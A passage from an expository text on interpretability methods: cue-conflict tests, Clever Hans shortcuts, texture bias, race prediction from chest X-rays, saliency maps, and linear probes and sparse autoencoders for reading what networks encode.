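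The corresponding evidence for the retinal networks is weaker. Delavari and colleagues started with a network that had learned to classify everyday objects. They trained only a new final layer for the first two passes through the data, then all the weights for another hundred. The AUC of 0.72 comes from the best version in the whole run, so it does not show whether the object network already separated male from female retinas. Their other network, which had already learned to classify sex in healthy eyes, reached 0.75. With 448 test photographs, the difference is too small to show that the earlier training helped.

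## Finding out which difference the network responds to

Many different rules can produce the same correct answers. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives the example of a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It might answer "cat" for pointed ears and "dog" for floppy ones, or "cat" for slit pupils and "dog" for round ones. If every cat in the test has pointed ears and slit pupils, and every dog has floppy ears and round pupils, both rules give the same answers, and testing the network on more pictures like these will not show which rule it uses.

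We can find out which difference the network responds to by testing it on pictures that break up the usual pairs of features. Suppose we edit photographs to produce all four combinations, show the network 100 pictures of each, and count its "cat" answers. The counts here are invented.

| | Slit pupils | Round pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 98 | 94 |
| Floppy ears | 7 | 3 |

An ordinary test would contain only animals with pointed ears and slit pupils or floppy ears and round pupils. The network would score 97.5 per cent on it, but a network that relied on pupils could score the same. In the full table, changing floppy ears to pointed ones adds 91 "cat" answers per hundred, whichever pupils the animal has. Changing round pupils to slit ones adds 4. The margin of error on each difference is about 4 points, so the ears clearly affect the network's answers, but the pupils may not.

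The cells are worth reading before they are averaged. If the counts had been 98, 5, 7 and 3, the network would rarely have answered "cat" unless both cues were present, but the average effects, about 47 points for the ears and 49 for the pupils, would have looked like an even split between the two cues.

Even the original table does not prove that the cue is the ears. Swapping the ears also changes the outline of the head, and the network may respond to that instead. Another test could separate these two cues, but each test compares only the cues that somebody has thought of. Budding also points out that such pictures distinguish the two rules without identifying what inside the network makes it follow one of them.

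### Conflict, removal and new sources

An investigator therefore begins by listing the cues that could produce the answers, including incidental ones such as the background, the camera and any writing on the picture. The investigator can then make the cues conflict, as with the ears and pupils, or remove or cover a cue and see whether performance falls. A third option is to test the network on data from another source, where accidental links between a cue and a class are less likely to hold.

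All of these can mislead. A conflict between cues shows which one the network follows, but the network may still use the other when the cues don't conflict. Removing a cue may have little effect if another cue carries the same information, or a large effect only because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. A new source usually changes several things at once, as the move to Moorfields did for the retinal network, and it won't reveal a shortcut that works in both sources.

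The best-known case of removal is that of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face, because he had learned to respond to subtle facial expressions. Computer scientists now use his name for any system that solves its task through a cue nobody intended.

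*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system, trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a small tag naming their source, and nobody had noticed that the tags went with horses. A map of the regions that contributed most to the answer "horse" highlighted the corner with the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the answer, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

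This classifier belonged to an older type that summarises the statistics of small patches of a picture, and was not a neural network. Budding, who cites the case, also says that every horse picture had the tag, but only a fifth did. The classifier must have used something else for the others, so a classifier can follow different rules for different pictures of the same class. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its maps by similarity, they found that it sometimes relied on the horse and rider, and sometimes on hurdles and other equestrian scenery.

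A neural network fine-tuned on the same photographs was also very accurate, and cutting out the tag hardly affected it. But it used a different shortcut. The network accepted only square pictures, so a program added borders to the others, and for aeroplanes the border was usually plain blue. Changing how the program filled the border strongly affected the network's output. Neither shortcut showed up in the accuracy scores, because the test and training photographs came from the same collection.

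### Shape against texture

The most influential cue conflict in this field concerns ordinary object recognition. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) examines whether networks recognise objects by shape, as people mostly do, or by texture. The networks it studies are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters all over a picture, and they were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

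The researchers first removed texture by using silhouettes and line drawings. Networks did much worse than people on these, but perhaps only because such pictures were too unlike photographs. They therefore used an algorithm that redraws one picture with the texture of another to produce, for example, a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures and showed them to people and networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96 per cent of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it 22 per cent of the time.

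The network's preference for texture seems to come more from its training pictures than from its design. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with that of a randomly chosen painting and trained the same kind of network on the result. This network chose shape over texture 81 per cent of the time. They also tested a network that could only combine evidence from patches nine pixels wide. The correct label was among its five best guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 10 per cent of the repainted ones. Because such small patches are often enough to predict the ordinary labels, training on those labels does little to make a network use the overall shape.

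Later work has found faults in the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture filled the background as well as the object, which could push networks towards texture, and that people answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which could push them towards shape. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture from the background only. This raised the shape scores of ordinary networks by as much as training on repainted pictures had on the standard test, so a higher score need not mean that a network grasps shape better.

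*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often disagreed about which texture a conflict picture contained. Kim and colleagues also object to scoring by ratio, because a network that gets the shape right 8 per cent of the time and the texture 2 per cent gets the same score as one with 80 and 20 per cent, although the second is far more sensitive to both. They chose clearer pictures, and classes that people recognise mainly by shape (an hourglass) or mainly by texture (a strawberry). On their test, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, or almost none, compared with 0.77 on the old test.

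Burgert and colleagues returned to removing information from pictures, but altered them less than silhouettes do. Smoothing away fine texture left an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 with 80 per cent of its usual accuracy. Cutting each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces left it with 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent. They conclude that these networks depend mostly on local shape, such as the contours of an object's parts. But shuffling also creates edges that no photograph has, and these could account for some of the drop.

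The measurements in the 2018 and 2025 papers are compatible, although their titles contradict each other. A network can depend on local shape in ordinary photographs and still classify by texture when an artificial picture combines a strong texture with a weak, conflicting outline. Removing a cue is the more relevant test for explaining a network's answers on ordinary pictures.

Newer networks also differ less from people than older ones did. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, modern training alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy on shuffled pictures from 28 to 62 per cent of normal. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, kept 76 per cent, the same as people. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in OpenCLIP, a family of models of this type, and in DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled pictures. The cue that networks rely on most also varies with the subject of the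 pictures. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, medical networks depended more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial pictures depended more on texture.

In vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, the wording of the question can affect which cue the model uses, so any test for the cue has to specify the question. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, asked such models to identify either the shape or the texture in conflict pictures. This shifted the answers without much effect on accuracy, though it did not fundamentally change which cue the models relied on. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) extends the method to seven pairs of cues and notes that a prompt can only select among features that reach the language part of the model.

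### Race in chest X-rays

Finding the cue a network uses is harder when people see no difference between the classes than when they can easily list likely cues, as with cats and dogs. The most thorough search for such a hidden cue concerns race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or White, which radiologists believe is almost impossible to judge from an X-ray. On chest X-rays the networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, even at hospitals that had supplied none of their training data. Networks trained on chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck also did well, with the lowest AUC (0.81) on mammograms.

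Gichoya and colleagues then tested a series of explanations, starting with body build. A network that relied on body-mass index alone could rank patients no better than the best prediction from the index itself, which had an AUC of only 0.55. Similar reasoning counts against breast density (0.54, or 0.61 combined with age) and the diseases on the patient's record (at most 0.61). Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave an AUC of 0.65. The networks also did as well on patients with no recorded finding as on everyone else.

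Bone density was another candidate, because earlier studies had found denser bone on average in Black patients, and dense bone looks bright on an X-ray. The researchers clipped the brightest parts of the images to remove this cue. The AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95, although some trace of bone may have remained.

These results show that none of these factors is the whole explanation, but Gichoya and colleagues accept that many weak cues together could still explain a good deal. Disease may matter more than the other tests imply, because a network trained on patients with equal rates of disease across races reached an AUC of only 0.75. That low figure may instead be because balancing the groups left too few images to train on.

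Next they degraded the pictures. A low-pass filter blurs a picture by removing fine detail, while a high-pass filter keeps the fine detail and removes broad variations in brightness. Networks trained on low-pass pictures did well until the blurring became severe, and those trained on high-pass pictures did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. Shrinking the pictures to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and at 4 by 4 pixels it was still better than chance.

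The researchers could not find a decisive region either. Covering any one square of a three-by-three grid made little difference, and in most cases a single square gave predictions nearly as good as those from the whole image. The area outside the lungs gave better predictions than the lungs, but both gave worse ones than the whole image.

Evidence about race is therefore spread across the picture and across coarse and fine detail. This makes it difficult to find the cue by removing information, because what remains is still enough to identify race. A network trained on filtered pictures may also learn to use cues that the original network never used, so its success shows that the filtered pictures contain information about race, but not what the original network responded to.

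Gichoya and colleagues doubted that the cue lay in how hospitals take X-rays, because the networks did well across hospitals, and those trained at a single site or on a single type of equipment did well too. In two of the data sets, the hospital had also imaged all patients by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". Later work makes this presumption doubtful. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that portable machines took 60.5 per cent of the frontal X-rays in one of the two, MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a hospital in Boston. Staff generally bring these machines, whose beam passes from front to back, to patients who are too ill to stand. For the rest, they use a fixed machine, whose beam passes from back to front. If patients of one race more often need an X-ray in bed, the direction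 of the beam will help to predict race. The same could be true at many hospitals, and then a test at a second hospital would not expose the shortcut.

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by William Lotter as evidence that settings of this kind contribute substantially to the detection of race. When Sutariya and Petersen cropped pictures to the lungs before training networks to diagnose disease, race became slightly harder to read from the networks' activations on pictures from a second hospital (an AUC of 0.59 instead of 0.62), but no harder on pictures from the first.

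Predicting race from a chest X-ray may not require anatomy. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the structure of nearly 300,000 X-rays and kept only the percentage of pixels at each shade of grey. Using these percentages, a method that combines many decision trees predicted race with an AUC of 0.77, well below what networks achieve with the whole image. The shades depend on the patient's body and also on the exposure and the machine, so the result could come from differences in the patients or in how the X-rays were taken.

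Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, trained a network to sort X-rays by race, then used an automated system to describe how the pictures it labelled White differed from those it labelled Asian, using only labels given with more than 95 per cent confidence. The White set had more tubes and implanted devices in particular positions, and seven of the ten leading differences for the Asian set described normal findings. Shen and colleagues conclude that networks predict race largely from non-biological factors, but their evidence does not establish this. The two groups of patients might differ in these ways whatever the network used, and the study did not remove or add any of these features to see whether the network's answers changed. The system also describes pictures in the vocabulary of radiology reports, so it would probably miss a slight shift in the shades of grey.

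Image acquisition probably explains some of the networks' success, but nobody has shown how much. It is also hard to ask whether the networks respond to race itself or to a stand-in, because race, as Gichoya and colleagues define it, is a social, political and legal construct that isn't visible in a chest. Any cue, whether it comes from the body or the machine, is at best a correlate of how people describe themselves. We can still ask which correlates would persist if hospitals treated and imaged everyone alike.

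### Maps of where the evidence lies

A saliency map colours a picture according to how much each point contributed to the network's answer. There are several ways to calculate one. The simplest measures how much the output would change if each point became slightly brighter or darker. Lapuschkin and colleagues used another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and passes shares of it backwards through the layers until every point in the picture has a score. For a picture with *d* numbers, the scores *R* add up to the output *f*(*x*):

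*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*<sub>*d*</sub> = *f*(*x*)

Such a map shows where the evidence is, and a person has to work out what that evidence is. This was easy with the horse pictures, since the corner with the tag contained little else, and cutting and pasting the tag confirmed the guess. It is much harder with a retinal photograph. If the map highlights the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, the network might be responding to the disc's colour, size or shape, or to the vessels that cross it. Korot and colleagues could likewise point to regions but could not name a feature.

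Maps can also miss evidence. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions the maps highlighted, the AUC for race fell but remained at 0.67 or more. People can also misread a collection of maps even if each one is accurate. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected the maps for all twenty classes by eye without noticing the aeroplane border, and found it only when a program grouped similar maps.

A more serious failure is that some maps depend very little on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, which destroys what the network has learned. The maps from some methods changed accordingly, but those from others, including guided backpropagation, looked much the same and still traced the edges of the object. A viewer could easily have taken these maps as evidence that the network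 had found the right part of the picture. A map is best treated as a suggestion about which cue to test next.

### Patterns that people cannot see

A person can recognise the cues discussed so far once someone points them out, but this may not be true of all cues. An adversarial example is a picture altered very slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a network gives the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many of these errors result from real patterns in the data, whereas many researchers had regarded them as defects of the networks.

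"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number. Suppose the two classes are labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and *f* is shifted to average zero. The feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when someone makes the small change to each picture that lowers *y* · *f*(*x*) the most. A feature that is useful but not robust helps to predict the label in unaltered pictures but fails under these changes.

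The main experiment tested whether networks learn features of this fragile sort. For each photograph in a training set, the researchers picked another class at random, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They used a trained network to calculate a tiny change that would make that network classify the photograph as the new class, then applied the change and relabelled the photograph to match. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person. The researchers then trained a new network on the altered photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with ordinary labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was right about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

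The visible content of the training pictures did not predict their labels, so the new network must have learned from the tiny changes. Those changes could help it classify ordinary photographs only if similar patterns occur there too and go with the right classes. But in a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network, yet training a new network on them did not help it classify ordinary photographs, so some of these errors do seem to be mere defects.

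One argument against networks relying on patterns that people cannot see is that people labelled the cats by looking at them, so they could not have meant an invisible pattern by "cat", even if one accompanies what they did mean. On this argument, a network that calls a picture of a dog "cat" because of such a pattern is wrong, however well the pattern predicts labels elsewhere. A practical worry is that anyone who can alter the picture can control the answer without being noticed. The pattern might also come from the way a particular collection of pictures was made, in which case it would fail on others.

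On the other hand, training rewarded only correct prediction, and these patterns do predict the labels of new photographs. A difference can be real even if people can't see it. If a network could predict a disease from a pattern in an X-ray that no radiologist could see, few patients would want it to ignore the pattern. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a similar tension in a network that learned to play video pinball. It scored by repeatedly nudging the table, without using the flippers. This is an excellent strategy in the game as programmed, but a real pinball machine would soon have ended play.

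The argument from labels works for cats but not for the retina, because nobody assigned the sex labels in UK Biobank by looking at eyes, so there is no visible standard that the network could have missed. Visibility is also a poor guide to whether a cue is a shortcut. The tag on the horse pictures was visible but useless outside that collection, and a pattern nobody can see might hold everywhere. The test for the retinal network is whether its cue still goes with sex in other people, photographed elsewhere. It did to a fair extent at Moorfields, so a cue peculiar to UK Biobank is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the two cameras came from the same manufacturer, and the X-ray studies suggest that a cue can work at several hospitals and still come from the way staff take the pictures.

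## Testing whether the distinction is encoded inside the network

Editing photographs and counting answers tests only a network's outputs. Researchers can also record every number the network computes and look for the distinction in these activations. They usually train a probe on the activations while keeping the network's own weights fixed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this work flourished between 2016 and 2019. Much of it concerned language, as do the main methods for checking a probe's results.

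### How to train a probe

Suppose a network has learned to detect diabetic eye disease, and someone wants to find out whether it also encodes the patient's sex. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a layer of the network.
2. Run the network on photographs of patients whose sex is on record, and save the layer's activation, *h*(*x*), for each photograph *x*.
3. Fit a classifier to some of these activations and their labels. The usual choice is *p*(*x*) = σ(*w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*), where *p* is the estimated probability that the patient is a woman, *w* holds one weight for each number in the activation, *b* is a constant and σ is the S-shaped curve. Fitting changes only *w* and *b*.
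4. Test the classifier on photographs of other patients.

Repeating this at each layer shows where the distinction is easiest to read. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) followed much the same steps with two language models and 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They took the activation at the last token, when the model had processed the whole text, and measured the AUC on examples the probe had not seen.

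Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's score depends on the network's training data, the type of probe and the probe's own data, as well as on the network itself.

Probing the original retinal network for sex would be less informative. A network that outputs "male" or "female" normally ends in a weighted sum much like the one in step 3, so a probe on its last hidden layer would be almost certain to succeed. In their paper on world models, Li and colleagues call an encoded property "emergent" only if no simple function could read it from the output. Their example is a network that was trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews but had a unit that tracked whether the review was favourable. One could instead probe the retinal network for possible cues, such as the angle between two vessels or the make of the camera.

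### Why probes are usually linear

The probe in step 3 is a linear readout, which means it takes a weighted sum of the activation. Each unit in the network's next layer starts the same way, so if a linear probe can read sex from a layer, a single unit in the next layer could compute the same sum. This is usually what researchers mean when they say that information is in a usable format.

Without such a limit, the result would mean very little. The retinal network gets its information about sex from the photograph, so a large enough probe trained on raw photographs would be another retinal network.

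Some researchers nevertheless prefer flexible probes, because a network may encode a property in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Belinkov cites the argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a layer holds. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to measure all the information, however hard it is to extract.

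Only experiments can show how often linear probes miss something. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, sorted the activations of five language models into groups that each contained words of one class and did not overlap with groups of another class. Four of the models needed only 17 groups for the 17 parts of speech, so straight boundaries could separate the classes. The fifth, RoBERTa-large, needed 1,487, but a linear classifier still got 99.97 per cent of its training examples right, so straight boundaries failed on very few of them.

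### When the probe does the work

A probe can also score well because the probe itself has learned the task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe trained to label parts of speech could learn to link the activation for "walk" with "verb", without using anything the network encodes about the word's role in the sentence.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes can memorise labels by giving them a second task with arbitrary labels. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared, so "walk" might always count as an adverb. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on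 the arbitrary ones.

A probe that scores 95 per cent on real labels and 91 per cent on control labels has a selectivity of 4 percentage points, the difference between the two scores. It can memorise nearly any label for any word, so its accuracy on the real labels may depend little on what the network encodes about grammar. A probe that scores 93 per cent on real labels and 60 per cent on control labels has a selectivity of 33 points. It is much worse at memorising, so most of its success on the real labels must come from some regularity in the activations.

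Hewitt and Liang found contrasts of this size in ELMo, an older language model, using about 40,000 training sentences and 45 parts of speech.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |

The first column alone gives no reason to choose between these probes. The small network often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, perhaps because it had combined the final "s" with signs that the word was part of a name. The linear probe made this mistake less often.

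If selectivity is low, this probe can't show whether the network has the information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on control labels fell substantially when the probes read a network with random weights, so a high control score depends partly on how clearly the activations identify each word, not only on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that the control task is unlike real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In the control task, each word always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

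It is also unclear how to apply the idea when the items are not words. In the retinal case, the patient could take the place of the word. We could give each patient a random label, put some of their photographs in the training set and the rest in the test set, and see whether the probe recovers the label. A high score would mean that the probe can recognise individual patients, probably by their vessels. But if no patient appears in both sets, as good practice requires, every probe will score about 50 per cent on the control labels, and selectivity will give no information beyond accuracy.

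### Networks with random weights

Another check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Such a probe often does well, because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, the lists of numbers it starts with for each word, and put an untrained layer above them. The small-network probe reached 97.1 per cent accuracy on this layer and 97.0 per cent on ELMo's trained second layer, so accuracy alone showed no benefit from training the layer. But selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained layer and 8.8 on the trained one, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising individual words when it was given the untrained layer.

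A linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 on the untrained layer. Selectivity this high therefore doesn't prove that a network learned the distinction, so researchers need both a control task and a comparison with an untrained network.

For an image network, the raw image is also a useful baseline. The grey shades of a chest X-ray are enough to predict race fairly well, and an untrained network would probably preserve much of that information. If a probe predicted race from a trained X-ray network's activations no better than from the raw image, we would learn little about the effect of training.

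### Measuring the effort a probe needs

Two probes can reach similar accuracy with very different amounts of effort. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure this effort in bits. In their setup, Alice has a set of activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, she needs −log₂ *p* bits to send a label, where *p* is the probability the probe gives to the correct answer. A label takes 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when *p* is 0.9.

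Alice and Bob must also come to share a probe. In one version of the method, Alice sends a small first batch of labels without any help. Both then train the same probe on that batch, use it to encode the next batch, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. If there are *K* classes and *t*₁ labels in the first batch, the total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(*y* | *h*)

where the sum runs over all later labels *y*, and *p* always comes from the probe trained on the batches before. If the activations separate the classes in a simple way, the probe learns the pattern from the first few batches and the rest cost little. A second version charges directly for describing the probe's weights, and gives similar results.

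On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5 per cent with real labels and 91.9 per cent with control labels. Measured by the second version, the real labels took 85 kilobits to send and the control labels 470, compared with about 5,100 for sending either without a probe. The method also removed units the probe did not need, leaving 55 and 35 in its two hidden layers for the real labels, and 272 and 260 for the control labels.

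Description length was also more consistent than accuracy. On ELMo's word vectors, accuracy was higher for the control labels than for the real ones (96.3 per cent against 93.7), because a control label depends only on the word, while a word's real part of speech often depends on the rest of the sentence. But the control labels had a description length of 267 kilobits, compared with 163 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, the control labels had the higher accuracy in eight but never the shorter description length.

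Description length is not always more sensitive than accuracy, though. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word vectors. The probe identified parts of speech with 97.8 per cent accuracy on ELMo and 95.7 per cent on the random version, so it made about twice as many mistakes on the random version. The description was only 31 per cent longer (273 kilobits against 209).

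### Shortcuts in the probe's own data

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can learn shortcuts just as the network can. If camera and sex are correlated in its data, the probe may detect the camera from the activations instead of sex. The checks above might not expose this, because the camera is a real regularity, a simple probe can learn it from a few examples, and a trained network may well encode it more clearly than an untrained one.

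The remedy is to match the two classes for the suspected confound, or to build control labels that preserve it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control labels. Its probes read activations from a language model's written-out reasoning and predict which of them will succeed when copied into the model during another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which kept the success rate at each position but broke any other link between activations and labels. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other, so they must have detected something besides position.

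Testing a probe on a different kind of data is a further safeguard. Tests on chat messages revealed the limits of Laubrock's probe, which was trained on news. Chance also affects a probe's accuracy, which Zhou and Srikumar found could vary by about 8 percentage points between training runs of the same type of probe.

### Why a failed probe does not show absence

A probe may fail because the information is in another layer or in a format the probe can't decode, or because the probe was trained on too few examples. It may also fail because the researcher described the property differently from how the network encodes it. This last cause is easy to overlook, and the study of Othello-GPT is the best-known example.

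In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move turns over any of the opponent's discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the next move in a game, using 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, such as "E3", without the rules or a picture of the board, yet its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time.

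Li and colleagues then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 per cent, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7 per cent, but on the random network their error was still about 25 per cent. The researchers concluded that the network encoded the board, but not linearly.

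Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels, marking each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with these labels, compared with 75 per cent with "black" and "white".

The labels matter so much because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when *m* × *t* is +1. A network can encode *m* and *t* separately so that a linear probe reads either one perfectly, but no weighted sum of them gives their product, which a probe with a hidden layer can compute. A linear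 probe could still recognise empty squares, which made up about 53 per cent of squares in the data of Li and colleagues. If it guessed the colour of the rest, it would be right on about 76 per cent of all squares, close to what the linear probes achieved.

Nanda and colleagues' baseline using a network with random weights is less convincing, because their linear probe scored only about 35 per cent on it, lower than one would expect from always answering "empty". The contrast between the two sets of labels is stronger evidence for "mine" and "yours", since the network and the type of probe were the same for both.

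Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions". People watching a game think of discs as black and white, but the rules treat the two players alike, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful for predicting legal moves. The result extends beyond one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and matched their activations to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples.

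The same could happen with retinas. The optic disc lies on the nasal side of the photograph, which is the left in one eye and the right in the other. A network might encode directions relative to the nose, and a linear probe for "left" and "right" would then fail even though the network encoded the eye's layout.

### Looking without labels

If the choice of labels can hide a distinction, it seems natural to look for structure in the activations first and name it afterwards. The most popular tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long list. The method assumes that the network being studied gives each feature its own direction, that it encodes more features than an activation has numbers, and that only a few features are present at a time.

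Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design. An encoder turns the activation *h* into a longer list *z*, and a decoder tries to rebuild *h* from it:

*z* = *f*(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>),  *ĥ* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

Training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total size of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Korznikov and colleagues turned activations of 2,304 numbers from a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, into lists of 73,728 entries. A person or another language model then looks at the inputs that make an entry large and proposes a description, such as "mentions of living rooms".

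Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether these entries make better probes. For each of their 113 questions, they picked the 16 or 128 entries that differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear probe to those alone. They expected this to help when examples were few, one class was rare, some labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts. They then used validation data to choose a method for each question, once from ordinary methods alone and once with the new probes included. With plentiful, balanced data, the new probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 questions, and overall results were slightly worse than without them. Including them also brought no meaningful gain when data were scarce or one class was rare. When labels were wrong or the texts changed, ordinary linear probes did better in a direct comparison.

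Work from 2026 mostly agrees. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a newer design that beat earlier autoencoders on one benchmark but did only marginally better on the same 113 questions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so the right answers are certain. Linear probes detected the features with a mean F1 score of 0.974 (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of detections that are correct), while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. The probes had the advantage of labels, which are also available to anyone who already knows which distinction to look for. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that how well autoencoders perform depends heavily on what they are compared with. Some favourable results came from comparing them with probes that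 read only the last token, and the advantage shrank in a study that gave ordinary probes access to the whole text.

A more basic worry is that a sparse autoencoder can produce plausible features even from a network that has learned nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and, in several settings, got features with interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. Text has structure, and random layers preserve some of it, so a feature that responds to legal terms need not reflect anything the model learned.

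Korznikov and colleagues instead trained autoencoders with the encoder or decoder held at or near its random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, three of four standard designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. The usual scores therefore can't establish that a trained autoencoder has found real features, although these experiments don't prove that it has found none.

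An inactive entry is weak evidence that the network doesn't encode a property, because an autoencoder may split one property among several entries or represent some cases with a more specific entry instead. For example, an entry for "female" might stay at zero for elderly women because another entry covers them. Other label-free methods have similar trouble linking what they find to a property. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, sorted a video model's activations into a small set of symbols. The symbols' frequencies differed reliably between kinds of action, but knowing the kind of action gave at most 0.12 of a possible 3 bits of information about the symbol, far too little to classify single videos. Label-free methods remain useful for exploration, especially where people have no name for the property, but a linear probe is the better first test of whether a network encodes sex.

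### What a good result supports

Suppose that a linear probe on a middle layer of the disease network correctly sorts 90 per cent of new patients by sex. The men and women are similar in age and were photographed with the same cameras. The probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples, and it does far worse on the raw pixels and on a copy of the network with random weights. We can then say that the layer holds information that separates the men from the women in these photographs, that training made this information easier to read, and that a single weighted sum can extract it. The probe may still depend on an unmatched correlate of sex, and the network may not use the information the probe reads.

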